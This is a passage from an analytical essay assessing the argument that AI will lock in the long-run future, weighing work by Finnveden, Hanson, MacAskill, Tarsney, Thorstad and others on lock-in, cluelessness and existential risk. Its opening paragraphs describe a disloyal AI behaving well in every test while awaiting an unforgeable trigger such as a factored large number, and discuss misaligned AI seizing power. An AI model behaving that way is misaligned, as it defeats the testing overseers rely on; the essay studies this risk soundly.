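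The testers would be at least as capable as the candidate if the institution never improved its AI. If it wanted stronger systems, it could improve them in small steps and have many testers examine each decision made by a slightly stronger candidate. But a disloyal system might behave well in every test and wait for a signal that the testers cannot produce, such as the publication of the factors of a particular enormous number, which are easy to check but extremely hard to find. The authors would supervise systems whenever they received such unusual inputs, and would rely on tools for reading their thoughts. They think an institution could more likely than not develop AI whose thoughts are readable enough, if it was willing to pay for it.

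All of this assumes that people can align AI. The paper argues that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of that problem. The AI need not be superhuman, its values need only be close to those of its makers, and it can be slow and expensive if a dominant institution bans faster rivals. If people fail even at this, the paper predicts that misaligned AI systems will rule, not that ordinary politics will return. It does not discuss whether that world would be stable. An AI system that had seized power would have the same reason as a human government to worry about its successors' loyalty, and if people had failed to solve alignment, it might not have a solution either. The paper therefore gives better support for the claim that an institution could use AI to stay in power than for the claim that misaligned AI systems would stay in power.

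### Disasters and rivals

Ord has estimated the risk that a natural disaster will cause human extinction or permanent collapse this century at about 1 in 10,000. If the risk stayed at that level for a million years, humanity would have only a 37 per cent chance of avoiding both. To last for millions of years, an institution must therefore withstand natural disasters better than humanity can today.

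An AI civilisation would probably survive natural threats. Asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight, and machines could run on nuclear power until the dust cleared. Biological diseases would not affect them. The sun will make Earth uninhabitable for complex life in one to two billion years, but by then the civilisation could have moved to a few nearby solar systems.

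Human opponents differ from other threats because they adapt. Finnveden and colleagues consider an institution that has uncontested military and economic dominance and can make as many loyal AI systems as it likes. Such an institution would not depend on anyone else's work, so strikes and boycotts could not bring it down, and it could assign an AI system to watch each person.

They argue that such surveillance would be affordable. In 2022, renting computing power at least roughly equal to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour. At that price, a full-time AI watcher would have cost about $88,000 a year, and watchers for eight billion people about $700 trillion, roughly seven times the output of the world economy. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 each decade. Even at the slowest of those rates, the annual cost would drop below $20 trillion in 20 years,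 and AGI might make the world much richer in the meantime.

The paper argues that an institution probably would not need to go so far. The institution would have to stop people from building extremely destructive weapons or a rival army, and from leaving for parts of space it does not yet control. It might also have to suppress a few ideas if its own AI systems were vulnerable to them. Otherwise it could leave people alone, and even let them vote to change its policies. The paper's main concern is computer security, because a single hack might do more damage in a world with centralised power.

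They consider the arguments about storage and about disasters and rivals solid, but are less sure about alignment and drift, because they cannot show that they have found every way values might change. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since even a completely stagnant society could achieve that. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and would give this a probability of at least 20 per cent, though no experiment comes close to testing such a figure.

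### Whether anyone would do it

The paper is mostly about what would be possible. Lock-in would also need some person, coalition or AI system that tries to bring it about and has enough control to succeed. But Formation Research allows that a society could drift into lock-in without anyone intending it.

People might want an outcome to last for many reasons. Some dictators have wanted lasting influence, but so might people with more attractive aims, such as libertarians who hope to protect individual freedom for good, or governments that agree never to allow a certain weapon. If AI made events move much faster, leaders might also have to stabilise society just to stay safe during their own lifetimes. Finnveden and colleagues note that a government could proceed in stages, aiming to be secure first for a few decades and then for centuries, and becoming surer of its values along the way.

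They think getting different powers to agree would be a bigger obstacle than cost. AI might help with this too, because rival states could jointly build systems to enforce a compromise that none of them could later break. But they accept that almost nobody may want an institution that even its founders could not change.

Karnofsky, and Finnveden and colleagues, argue more generally that a society that has not locked anything in can still do so later, while one that has stays as it is. Even a small yearly chance of lock-in therefore becomes large given enough time. A chance of 1 in 10,000 each year, for instance, adds up to about 63 per cent over 10,000 years and more than 99 per cent over 50,000.

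This is a good reason to expect some kind of lock-in eventually, provided the yearly chance does not fall towards zero. It gives weaker support to premise 3, which is about the outcome of the AI transition. If lock-in came 20,000 years after the transition, people or machines might by then have replaced most of what the transition produced. Karnofsky's partial answer is that digital people could think and act much faster than we do, so a great deal of history might take place before the end of this century. Lock-in would then come in fewer years, but just as much history would come before it, and values could change during that history.

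He says this is uncertain and calls lock-in one of the less developed parts of his series. He describes three possible futures: governments lock in whatever they choose, competition fills the galaxy with the most ambitious and aggressive beings, or the future stays open. He argues that this century would be important even if the future stayed open, because it could have led to one of the other two. He also thinks most of his thesis holds without lock-in, since this century would still be the last chance to shape the change from a world run by people to one run by something very different.

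The claim about other causes is less robust than Karnofsky's thesis, because without lock-in premise 3 fails.

### Hanson's objections

Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) criticises *What We Owe the Future*, in which the philosopher William MacAskill warns that AGI could let those in power fix their values indefinitely. Some of Hanson's objections apply equally to Finnveden and colleagues.

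Hanson points out that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation for a very long time would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues agree that aliens are the most likely thing to end an otherwise stable order. They expect that we won't see any for billions of years, and note that the order could survive in territory it already occupied if that territory is easy to defend. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will leave only a few dozen nearby galaxies within reach, so an institution that controlled that group by then would never meet outsiders again. Hanson is right that the prospect of meeting aliens rules out confidence that an outcome would last forever. But a billion years is about 200,000 times as long as recorded history, which is long enough to support premise 3.

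He also has more basic doubts about whether values stay stable. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, but their goals can change, as can those of individual people. Software can be copied forever but degrades over time. He sees good reasons to doubt that AGI would keep its values in a separate part that learning cannot affect.

The comparison with firms and nations is weaker than it looks, because they have to keep hiring or raising new people who never fully share the old aims, and they cannot reset anyone. Software often stops working because the machines and programs around it change, and an institution that controlled its surroundings could prevent that. But people's values change even when nobody is replaced, and Finnveden and colleagues admit that AGI might be similar. The remaining dispute is whether their system of tests and resets would catch the changes. Nobody has run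 such a system even for a decade, so neither side has much evidence.

Hanson also doubts that one power will take over. He finds a world of competing immortals easy to imagine, and thinks only an extremely fast jump in a single AI system's ability could plausibly prevent it. Karnofsky describes other routes to a lasting outcome. The first country to automate research might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months, or the major powers might divide up the galaxy by treaty. Settlements in space might also be much easier to defend than to attack, so each could keep its own values without anyone ruling them all. In an online discussion of a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, one commenter put the chance that defenders will have the advantage at perhaps 80 per cent, but this is a guess, because nobody has designed the weapons yet.

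Without such an advantage, competition could wear down even well-protected values, because a society that devotes many resources to staying the same may lose to one that does not. Storage would take few of those resources, since Finnveden would protect only a few crucial files, such as the minds of the main decision-makers. Banning new technology would be far more dangerous for a society with rivals. Karnofsky replied to Hanson that modern states have differed widely in ideology and in their respect for human rights while remaining economic and military competitors, which suggests that a society can keep some values without becoming much less competitive.

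Hanson thinks competition might itself stabilize values in the long run, as the fittest ones spread. MacAskill wants institutions strong enough to limit this process and give people time to reflect on what is good. Hanson thinks such institutions are the greater danger, since they could impose one set of values much sooner. If he is right about competition, the outcome could last a very long time without any ruler to enforce it. But this would satisfy premise 3 while undermining premise 4, because the same values would tend to prevail whatever people did during the AI transition.

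## Whether people today can predictably change that outcome

Premise 5 says that people today can shift the outcome of the AI transition in a direction they can predict. This requires premise 4, that the outcome could go more than one way. Premise 5 could be false even if AI set up an order that lasted a million years, because people who foresaw that order could still have no idea how to get a better one.

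### Importance and leverage

Many people are drawn to AI by the argument that the far future matters most, technology will change it enormously, and AI will probably change it more than other technologies, so working on AI is a good way to influence the future. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk at an effective altruism conference in London, Garfinkel (2018) largely accepted the premises but denied that the conclusion follows. Electricity, steel, the wheel and the steam engine transformed the world, yet it is hard to think of anything an individual could have done early on that would have had a lasting and foreseeably good effect. Someone in England in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to turn out well for people today would hardly have known where to start. To have that kind of influence, people need to find an outcome that is still undecided, is likely to last once settled,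 and can be recognised beforehand as good or bad.

One listener objected that AI is different because it solves problems by itself. Garfinkel partly agreed, saying that people may hand more and more decisions to machines until they can't take them back, which never happened with steam engines. But he did not expect this to happen soon, and if the handover took a thousand years, he doubted that anyone now could do much about how it went. AI systems now do a good part of AI research, so a handover that slow looks less likely than it did in 2018. People alive today could still act during a fast handover, but they would have less time to find out what helps.

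A more encouraging example comes from almost the same years as Garfinkel's Englishman. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill points out that the founders of the United States wrote liberal values into a constitution, and that these values have survived in recognisable form ever since. If the United States reaches superintelligence first, and AI-enforced institutions then rest on those values, the founders will have steered the far future in a direction they would have liked. It is far from certain that both will happen. The founders would also have done this by designing a government rather than by working on steam engines, so the best way to influence a technological transition may be to work on something other than the technology.

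Garfinkel was still fairly optimistic about work on AI. He knew of no cause that offered high assurance of long-run impact, and he thought fewer than a hundred people were working on AI safety or governance with the very long run in mind. The field has since grown, which weakens the second reason.

### Three factors

A small model helps to locate the disagreement:

expected lasting effect = chance that the transition happens × chance that its outcome lasts × expected shift caused by the action.

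Here the shift is the change in the probability that the world ends up with the better of two lasting outcomes. The numbers below are invented for illustration. Suppose the transition has an 80 per cent chance of happening and its outcome has a 30 per cent chance of lasting. Suppose also that a project would change the probability of the better outcome by one in a million, up or down. If it helps with probability q and otherwise does equal harm, the expected shift is (2q − 1) × one in a million.

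| Chance that the project helps | Expected shift, per billion | Expected lasting effect, per billion |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 240 |
| 75% | 500 | 120 |
| 60% | 200 | 48 |
| 51% | 20 | 4.8 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 45% | −100 | −24 |

The same effort would also have an effect if the transition didn't happen, and there is a 20 per cent chance that it won't. That world would be more familiar, so suppose the project has a 90 per cent chance of helping there. But laws and customs would keep changing, so suppose its effects have only a 1 per cent chance of lasting. The expected lasting effect is 0.2 × 0.01 × 800, or 1.6 per billion.

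On these numbers, the effect through AI is larger if the chance of helping is above about 50.3 per cent. That threshold assumes a mistake would do no more harm than a success would do good. If a mistake would do twice as much harm, a project with a 60 per cent chance of helping has an expected effect of −48 per billion. Such mistakes are easy to imagine, since even an improvement in alignment techniques could help a bad government.

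The first two factors are the same for every project that works through AI. They can show that the subject is important, but a donor can't use them to decide which project to fund, or whether any is worth funding. The argument Garfinkel criticised is about the first two factors and assumes the third.

### The claim that only extinction lasts

Some longtermists think the third factor is close to zero for everything except survival. In their view, the effects of most actions fade over long periods, but extinction is permanent, so altruists should prevent extinction rather than try to improve the future if humanity survives.

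MacAskill replies that this scepticism would also undercut the long-run case for preventing an AI takeover. AI systems that disempowered or killed humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilisation of their own, so to call a takeover bad for the long run, one has to judge that their civilisation would be worse than ours. MacAskill sees no strong reason why someone could make that judgement but not say whether a world dominated by the United States would turn out better or worse than one dominated by China.

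This argument works well against anyone who wants to fund alignment for the sake of the far future but dismisses all other attempts to improve it. A more thorough sceptic can accept the point and oppose AI takeover only for the sake of people alive now. Someone might also be 80 per cent sure that a civilisation run by misaligned AI would be worse but only 52 per cent sure about the two countries, and the table shows how much that difference matters. MacAskill considers whether futures under human direction may resemble one another far more than they resemble futures under AI. He answers that they probably still differ dramatically in value, which supports premise 4 but does not show that anyone can predict which ones will be good.

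He then lists ways in which events of this century could have effects as lasting as extinction. Some of them would give people more control over the future:

- AGI-run institutions could enforce a constitution or a treaty indefinitely, as the previous section described.
- Rulers could stop dying. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind in the 1950s and filling the army, the police and the Politburo with the copies.
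- People could design their successors. A dictator who could choose what citizens want would not need to spy on them.
- People could rewrite their own minds, so that a religious zealot, for instance, could make his faith immune to any future evidence.

Other developments would remove what used to upset rulers' plans. Once people have invented nearly everything there is to invent, new technology will no longer overturn the existing order. And if star systems prove easy to defend, their first owners can keep them, so the rule for sharing them out would matter a great deal. "Finders keepers" would favour whichever groups were strongest when settlement began, and an auction would favour the richest.

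A world government could also secure itself in stages, using 10 safe years to gain another 20, and then another 40. The Forethought essay calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each stage were twice as long as the last, seventeen stages would cover more than a million years, but all of them would have to succeed. If each has a 95 per cent chance of success, the chance that all seventeen succeed is about 42 per cent. At 99 per cent each, it is about 84 per cent.

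It is clear which outcome to aim for with only some of these mechanisms. MacAskill is most definite about dictatorship. The people likely to win absolute power are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic, and they would never have to defend their views against critics. Preventing one person from ruling the world is therefore fairly likely to improve the long-run future. It is much harder to know which rule for dividing up the stars would be best.

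MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly because of things other than human extinction or AI takeover. That would reduce the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of possible values from their average, by only about 18 per cent, so most of the uncertainty would remain in 2100. He bases the figure on his own judgement rather than deriving it from the mechanisms. It estimates how much events this century will settle the future's value, not how much anyone can steer those events.

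### Convergence

The previous section ended with Hanson's suggestion that competition might favour the same values in the long run whatever people do. A more optimistic possibility is that people and AI systems who reflect carefully will all come to agree about what is good. It would then hardly matter who holds power at the start, and the model's third factor would be zero because the two outcomes would be the same.

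MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse discuss such hopes in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an earlier essay in the same series. They wouldn't rely on agreement, but groups that continue to disagree might still strike bargains. If one group cares mostly about its own planet and another about distant galaxies, each can get most of what it wants. But bargaining requires more than one group to have power, because a dictator has no reason to compromise.

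The mechanisms MacAskill lists could also prevent convergence. He cites the physicist Max Planck's idea that science progresses mainly because older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If moral progress works the same way, a generation that chooses its successors' preferences may make its own mistakes permanent. People who have made a belief unshakeable also won't take part in any later agreement. So someone who believes in convergence still has reason to work for a transition that leaves people free to argue and change their minds, but has less reason to care which country leads, as long as the leader allows that freedom.

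### Washing out

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2022) calculates how quickly the effects of long-run work would have to fade for it to do less good than work that helps people soon. He considers actions that aim to put the world into a better state and keep it there. For such an action to have a lasting effect, the better state has to last, and the worse state would also have had to last if the action had failed. A reform that others would have won fifty years later makes only fifty years of difference, even if it stands forever. Convergence would erase effects in this way, because a world that started with bad values would improve anyway.

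Tarsney supposes that events which wipe out the difference come along at an average rate of r per year. For someone trying to prevent extinction, such an event might be a later catastrophe that kills everyone anyway, or the arrival of another intelligent species to take humanity's place. The chance that no such event has happened by year t is e^(−rt). If civilisation stays on Earth, the expected value of the action is

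p × v × ∫ e^(−rt) dt,

where p is the change in the probability of the better state, v is the value of being in that state for a year, and the integral runs until Earth becomes uninhabitable. When r is not too small, this comes to about p × v / r. In a second version, people settle space at a tenth of the speed of light, and the yearly value grows roughly with the cube of time as they reach more stars.

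He compares spending $1 million on preventing existential catastrophe with spending it on public health in poor countries, which he estimates would add about 10,000 years of healthy life. He deliberately makes an assumption unfavourable to preventing catastrophe, which is that all of humanity, working on nothing else for a thousand years, could raise its chance of surviving that long by only one percentage point. On that assumption, $1 million raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The table gives the value of spending on preventing catastrophe as a multiple of the value of the health spending, counting only benefits more than a thousand years away.

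| Average time until the difference is gone | If people stay on Earth | If people settle space |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 100 million years | 1.2 | 4.4 trillion |

On these assumptions, the long-run case is very fragile if humanity stays on Earth. It is much stronger if $1 million reduces risk by one in ten billion and the future solar system holds a hundred times as much value as Earth does today. The project then wins even if r is as high as 0.6 per cent a year.

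Uncertainty also strengthens the case for the long-run project. If there is only one chance in a thousand that people will settle space and, if they do, one chance in a thousand that the difference will last a million years or more on average, the project is still worth at least 47 times as much as the health programme. Tarsney is uneasy about this result because the choice then depends on minuscule probabilities of astronomical benefits, and it is unclear whether anyone should choose on that basis.

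He also suspects that changes to values and institutions fade sooner than the effects of preventing extinction, because later generations can more easily undo them, or bring them about if the first attempt fails. The best reply is that AI might make these changes fade much more slowly. If the transition locks in whatever values and institutions are in place at the time, a reform made today only has to survive until then. If a reform has a 1 per cent chance of being lost each year, it has a 78 per cent chance of surviving for 25 years and a 37 per cent chance of surviving for a century, but only about one chance in 23,000 of surviving for a thousand years. An early transition with lock-in would therefore make many more present efforts matter in the long run, including efforts unrelated to computers.

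### Not knowing which way to push

In Tarsney's formula, p could be negative, but he assumes that nobody would fund the project unless they expected it to help. The philosopher G. E. Moore gave a reason to doubt this assumption in 1903, when he wrote that no one who chooses rationally relies on forecasts beyond a few centuries. Philip Tetlock's studies of political experts give this doubt some support, because accuracy fell towards chance, but stayed above it, on forecasts about five years out. Tarsney knows of no data on forecasts of more than a century.

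Tarsney thinks people lack knowledge more than power. Someone who knew the true chances of every result of every action could write a book of instructions for the world's key people and persuade them to follow it by including a few revolutionary theorems and some surprising predictions that came true.

Philosophers call the ordinary person's position cluelessness. Hilary Greaves separates a harmless kind from a troubling kind. In the harmless kind, helping a stranger across the road might, through a long chain of accidents, lead to the birth of a tyrant or prevent one. We have no reason to think either is more likely, so the two possibilities cancel. The troubling kind arises when there are serious reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them, as with alignment research that could prevent a takeover or strengthen a dictatorship. A person might then be able to say only that the chance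 of helping is somewhere between 40 and 70 per cent. With the numbers used earlier, the expected lasting effect lies anywhere from −48 to +96 per billion. An exact 50 per cent chance would give an expected effect of zero, but this range leaves open whether the expected effect is good or bad.

Anthony DiGiovanni adds the problem of unawareness. An action could turn out in many ways that nobody has thought of, so carefully studying the known scenarios may not narrow the range of possible outcomes.

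The long-run effects of other causes are just as hard to foresee, so cluelessness doesn't give altruists a reason to choose another cause for its long-run effects. Bed nets, for example, also change who is born and how countries develop. Cluelessness is a better argument for judging actions by their effects in the near future, which people understand much better. Premise 6 no longer guides decisions for someone who does that. The argument is weaker when nearly all the reasons support the same conclusion, as they seem to when the question is whether to give a sadist control of the world.

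### The hinge of history

Doubts about foresight might also be a reason to wait and let better-informed people act. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that we live at the hinge of history, when people's choices matter more than at any other time. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) argued that people today are quite unlikely to be among the very most influential of the astronomical number who will ever live. He measured a person's influence by the expected good they can do by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it for later.

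He first argues that, before looking at any evidence, people should treat themselves as a random draw from everyone who ever lives. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, someone's chance of being among the million most influential is one in 100 million. To raise that to one in ten, the evidence would have to be about ten million times as likely if they were in that group as if they were not. A clinical trial that just reaches statistical significance gives a factor of about 3, and the case for AI lock-in consists of informal arguments.

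MacAskill adds that people who believe they live at the decisive moment have probably made a mistake somewhere. More than two thousand years ago, the Chinese minister Li Si told his king that the chance to unify the world was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Garfinkel suggests it is a related warning sign when a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons keep changing. He had noticed his own reasons shift from accidents with powerful AI towards the risk of war.

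The second argument is that people's influence over the future has been growing along with their knowledge. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, knew almost nothing about threats to human survival, and held moral views that most people now reject. That person would have done better to leave money to us. By the same reasoning, we should leave ours to future people who know more than we do. The money would also grow in the meantime, by about 17,000-fold over 200 years at a real return of 5 per cent a year.

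MacAskill grants that the present is unusual in two ways. Everyone still lives on one planet, so any given sum is a large share of all resources. Economic growth is also far too fast to continue. After 10,000 years of even 2 per cent annual growth, the economy would produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. But the next few centuries may be just as unusual, so he does not think these facts make people alive now unique.

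Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that the first argument assumes a huge future population, although people who believe in the hinge usually do so because they fear extinction. If the number of people to come is uncertain, the starting probability should be the average of one divided by that number, which can be vastly larger than one divided by the average number. For example, a 10 per cent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last makes the probability of being among the million most influential people at least about one in 77,000. However, nearly all of that probability comes from worlds in which humanity soon dies out. The reply therefore gives more support to people who want to prevent extinction than to people who want to shape a very long future. The latter still need strong evidence that the decisive moment comes early.

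Mogensen also finds the line between spending and investing unclear. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting more altruists as investment but seems to count changing a society's values as spending. If investment means using resources now for a distant result, nearly everything a longtermist does is investment, and the question of whether to wait has no clear meaning.

Waiting also makes sense only if later people will still be able to act. By 2025, MacAskill was citing forecasts of a 77 per cent chance that AGI would arrive by 2045, and he expected events this century to determine about a third of the variance in the future's value. That is hard to reconcile with his earlier doubts, although events this century could matter that much even if people alive now don't know how to influence them for the better. A donor who takes those forecasts seriously can't count on 200 years of growth. In 20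 years at 5 per cent, a fund grows only about 2.7-fold, so most of the gain needed to justify waiting would have to come from what people learn in the meantime.

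## Preventing nuclear war and engineered pandemics

Premise 1 is that no catastrophe from another source stops the development of AI first. A nuclear war could stop it, and so could an engineered pandemic, which is an outbreak of a pathogen that people have altered or built. Work to prevent these catastrophes is compatible with the claim about AI, because it affects whether there will be a future for AI to shape.

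The work is also valuable apart from its effect on the far future. Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than 5 billion people could die after a nuclear war between Russia and the United States, mostly because smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Reisner and colleagues expect less smoke and milder effects. Lowering the chance that everyone dies by 0.1 percentage point would save about 8 million people alive today, on average, though the long-run value is harder to estimate.

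### Survival times quality

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, uses a simple model of that value, which Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* also sets out:

expected value of the future = chance of surviving × quality if people survive.

Surviving means avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. Quality is the average value of the futures in which people survive, as a share of the best future humanity could feasibly reach.

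Suppose that, if humanity survives, the future will on average be 50 per cent as good as the best feasible one. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points then adds 0.001 × 0.5, or 0.0005, of the value of the best feasible future. If survival is nearly certain anyway, raising average quality from 50 to 50.05 per cent adds about as much. The benefit of cutting extinction risk is proportional to average quality.

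| Average quality if people survive | Value of cutting extinction risk by 0.1 point | Equivalent change in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0009 | up 0.09 point |
| 0.5 | 0.0005 | up 0.05 point |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | up 0.01 point |
| 0 | 0 | none |
| −0.2 | −0.0002 | down 0.02 point |

MacAskill's view is close to an 80 per cent chance of survival and a future whose quality, if we survive, is 10 per cent of the best feasible. On those numbers, removing all the risk would gain 2 per cent of the value of the best feasible future, and perfecting the quality would gain 72 per cent. Raising quality from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing every threat to survival. But he thinks quality is probably harder to improve than survival, so he considers the two kinds of work roughly comparable in value.

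Because the model multiplies its factors, success at one task makes the other more valuable. MacAskill counts an AI takeover as a failure to survive, so averting a pandemic only gets the world as far as the AI transition. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the transition destroys nearly all the value, averting the pandemic is worth about 20 per cent less. Better alignment research would restore some of that value. The long-run value of preventing a pandemic therefore depends on AI, even if AI has nothing to do with the pathogen.

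MacAskill lowers the figure further because a world that comes close to destroying itself is more likely than most to be badly coordinated. The futures saved by preventing catastrophe are therefore probably worse than average. If their quality is 0.3 when the average is 0.5, the 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk is worth 0.0003.

### If the expected future is bad

Some suffering-focused writers fear the case in the last row of the table. Tomasik gives a 70 per cent chance that space settlement causes more suffering than it prevents, but that alone would not put someone in that row, because the size of the good and bad outcomes matters too. With those odds, if bad futures score −0.3 and good ones 0.8, the average is slightly positive, at 0.03. If good futures score only 0.5, the average is −0.06, and preventing extinction makes the long run worse in expectation.

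The sign also depends on how much suffering counts relative to happiness. In draft work, MacAskill estimates that suffering deserves roughly 4 to 10 times as much weight. A future with ten units of happiness and two of suffering would be worth +2 at a weight of 4 and −10 at a weight of 10. He expects suffering to be less common than missed chances for happiness and suspects that adding to the good is usually the higher priority, though he is far from certain.

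Someone who expects a bad future still has no reason to welcome a war. Most wars and pandemics would leave survivors, who would suffer terribly and might build a worse future. If the expected value of the future is negative, the long-run reason to prioritize preventing extinction disappears, but protecting people alive now is still a reason to prevent it.

### How much risk there is to remove

The best-known estimates come from Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, which put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the following hundred years at one in six. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting ordinary events) estimated the chance of a narrower outcome, human extinction by 2100. Karger and colleagues published the median answers in *Forecasting Existential Risks*.

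| Cause | Ord, existential catastrophe | Specialists, extinction | Superforecasters, extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 3.3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
| All causes | 17% | 6% | 1% |

Ord's estimates differ from the others partly because he also counts catastrophes that people survive but never recover from. But the specialists and superforecasters answered the same question and still differ a hundredfold on engineered pandemics. Nobody has ever scored a forecast of extinction, so no track record can show who is right. AI ranks first in all three columns, but the rankings differ on whether engineered pandemics or nuclear war comes second. A donor who uses these numbers to choose between those two therefore has to decide which forecasters to trust.

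### Risk before the transition

If the AI transition ends the risk of nuclear war and engineered pandemics, only the risk in the years before the transition matters. With a constant annual risk r, the chance of at least one catastrophe in those n years is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

| Annual risk | Over 10 years | Over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| 0.035% | 0.35% | 1.7% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
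| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% |

The first row is close to what the superforecasters' figures for nuclear war and engineered pandemics imply, and the second comes from spreading Ord's figures for the same two risks evenly over the century. The last row might suit someone who also counts smaller disasters that would halt AI for a time.

On Ord's figures, there is about a third of a percentage point of risk to remove if the transition comes in ten years, and about five times as much if it comes in fifty. An early transition also makes quick measures more useful. A treaty that takes fifteen years to negotiate can't reduce a danger that ends in ten, although it may still save lives if the transition comes late.

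The assumption of constant risk is convenient but doubtful. A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage from AI might attack while it still can, which would make the last years before the transition more dangerous than earlier ones.

### The time of perils

If AI does not end later risks, there is more risk to remove, but the whole future is worth less. Thorstad (2022) shows how much this matters in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, and again in the longer paper *High risk, low reward*. His simplest model, taken from Ord, gives every century of human life the same value v and the same risk r of extinction, so the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. The future is then worth only four centuries if the risk is 20 per cent a century, and 999 if it is 0.1 per cent.

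Suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks alone. The gain is f × v, whatever the initial risk. A higher risk leaves more to remove, but it also means that the people saved will probably die in some later catastrophe, and the two effects cancel exactly. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than one extra century.

This is a problem for people who say both that the risk is very high and that reducing it has astronomical value. Thorstad thinks their best response is to argue that humanity is in a "time of perils", the astronomer Carl Sagan's name for a dangerous period that a civilisation may pass through on its way to safety. For this argument to work, the period has to be short and the risk afterwards has to be close to zero. The next table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent, measured in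 centuries of human life at today's value.

| Risk per century after the danger ends | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 per cent chance of death every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first to spend heavily on staying alive, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and does better to enjoy the time left.

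Allowing for growth helps much less when risk is high. If the value of a century grows with the square of time, the same one-tenth cut in risk is worth about 50,000 of today's centuries when the risk is a constant 0.2 per cent per century, but fewer than five when it is 20 per cent.

Thorstad finds the usual arguments that the danger will end weak. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they give few details. The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that new technology causes most of the risk, and that each country would rather leave the spending to others. He sets aside another argument, that AI could put civilisation under the control of a single body able to manage every such risk.

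The long-run case for preventing pandemics is modest without that argument and may be enormous with it. But the argument depends on premises 2 and 3, the claims that AI will hold most of the power and that the outcome will last. Someone who rejects both can't use it to claim astronomical stakes for preventing pandemics. The order that ends the danger could also be a tyranny, in which case the future would be long but of low quality.

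### Whether survivors would recover

A catastrophe would have to be very severe to cause human extinction. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, Rodriguez considers what would happen to survivors if the world's food, water, power and governments all failed at once.

| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Her view of extinction within a generation |
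|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | none | exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | ruined infrastructure, severe cooling | very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | ruined infrastructure, temporary cooling | fairly unlikely |

She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. Leftover supplies could last the survivors a year or more while they learned to feed themselves, and between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming. The survivors would be scattered, so a local drought or epidemic would not reach them all. If 8 million people lived in 800 separate groups and each group had a 99 per cent chance of dying out, the chance that all of them would die out is about 1 in 3,000.

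That calculation assumes that the groups' fates are independent, as Rodriguez says. If there were a 5 per cent chance of something that killed every group, such as a pathogen that persisted in animals everywhere, the risk would be at least 5 per cent however many groups there were. Natural disasters strike some places harder than others, but someone designing a weapon may try to make it equally deadly everywhere.

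Survivors of a catastrophe might also fail to rebuild. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a collapse can last for centuries and still be recoverable, so anyone who calls it permanent has to explain why the survivors could never rebuild. In a draft from 2019–2020, Rodriguez put the probability of eventual recovery between 97 and 99.99 per cent. Our species took about 250,000 years to reach modern technology. She guessed that books, tools and scrap would make the second attempt 3 to 90 times as fast, and estimated that recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 on pessimistic assumptions. She then estimated the chance that a natural disaster would kill everyone before they recovered, using a risk of 1 in 870,000 a year.

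The odds are high largely because she counts natural extinction as the only way to fail, which assumes that people who survive long enough will industrialise again. Farming began independently in several places, but industry began only once. *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse* reports an argument that this was a "lucky shot", since China and Bengal had most of the supposed ingredients and did not industrialise. But other countries copied Britain too soon for anyone to see whether they would have industrialised on their own, so this one case can't settle whether it was luck. Rodriguez published the draft with a warning that parts of it were probably substantially wrong, and said that she had become more pessimistic, mainly because of extreme climate change.

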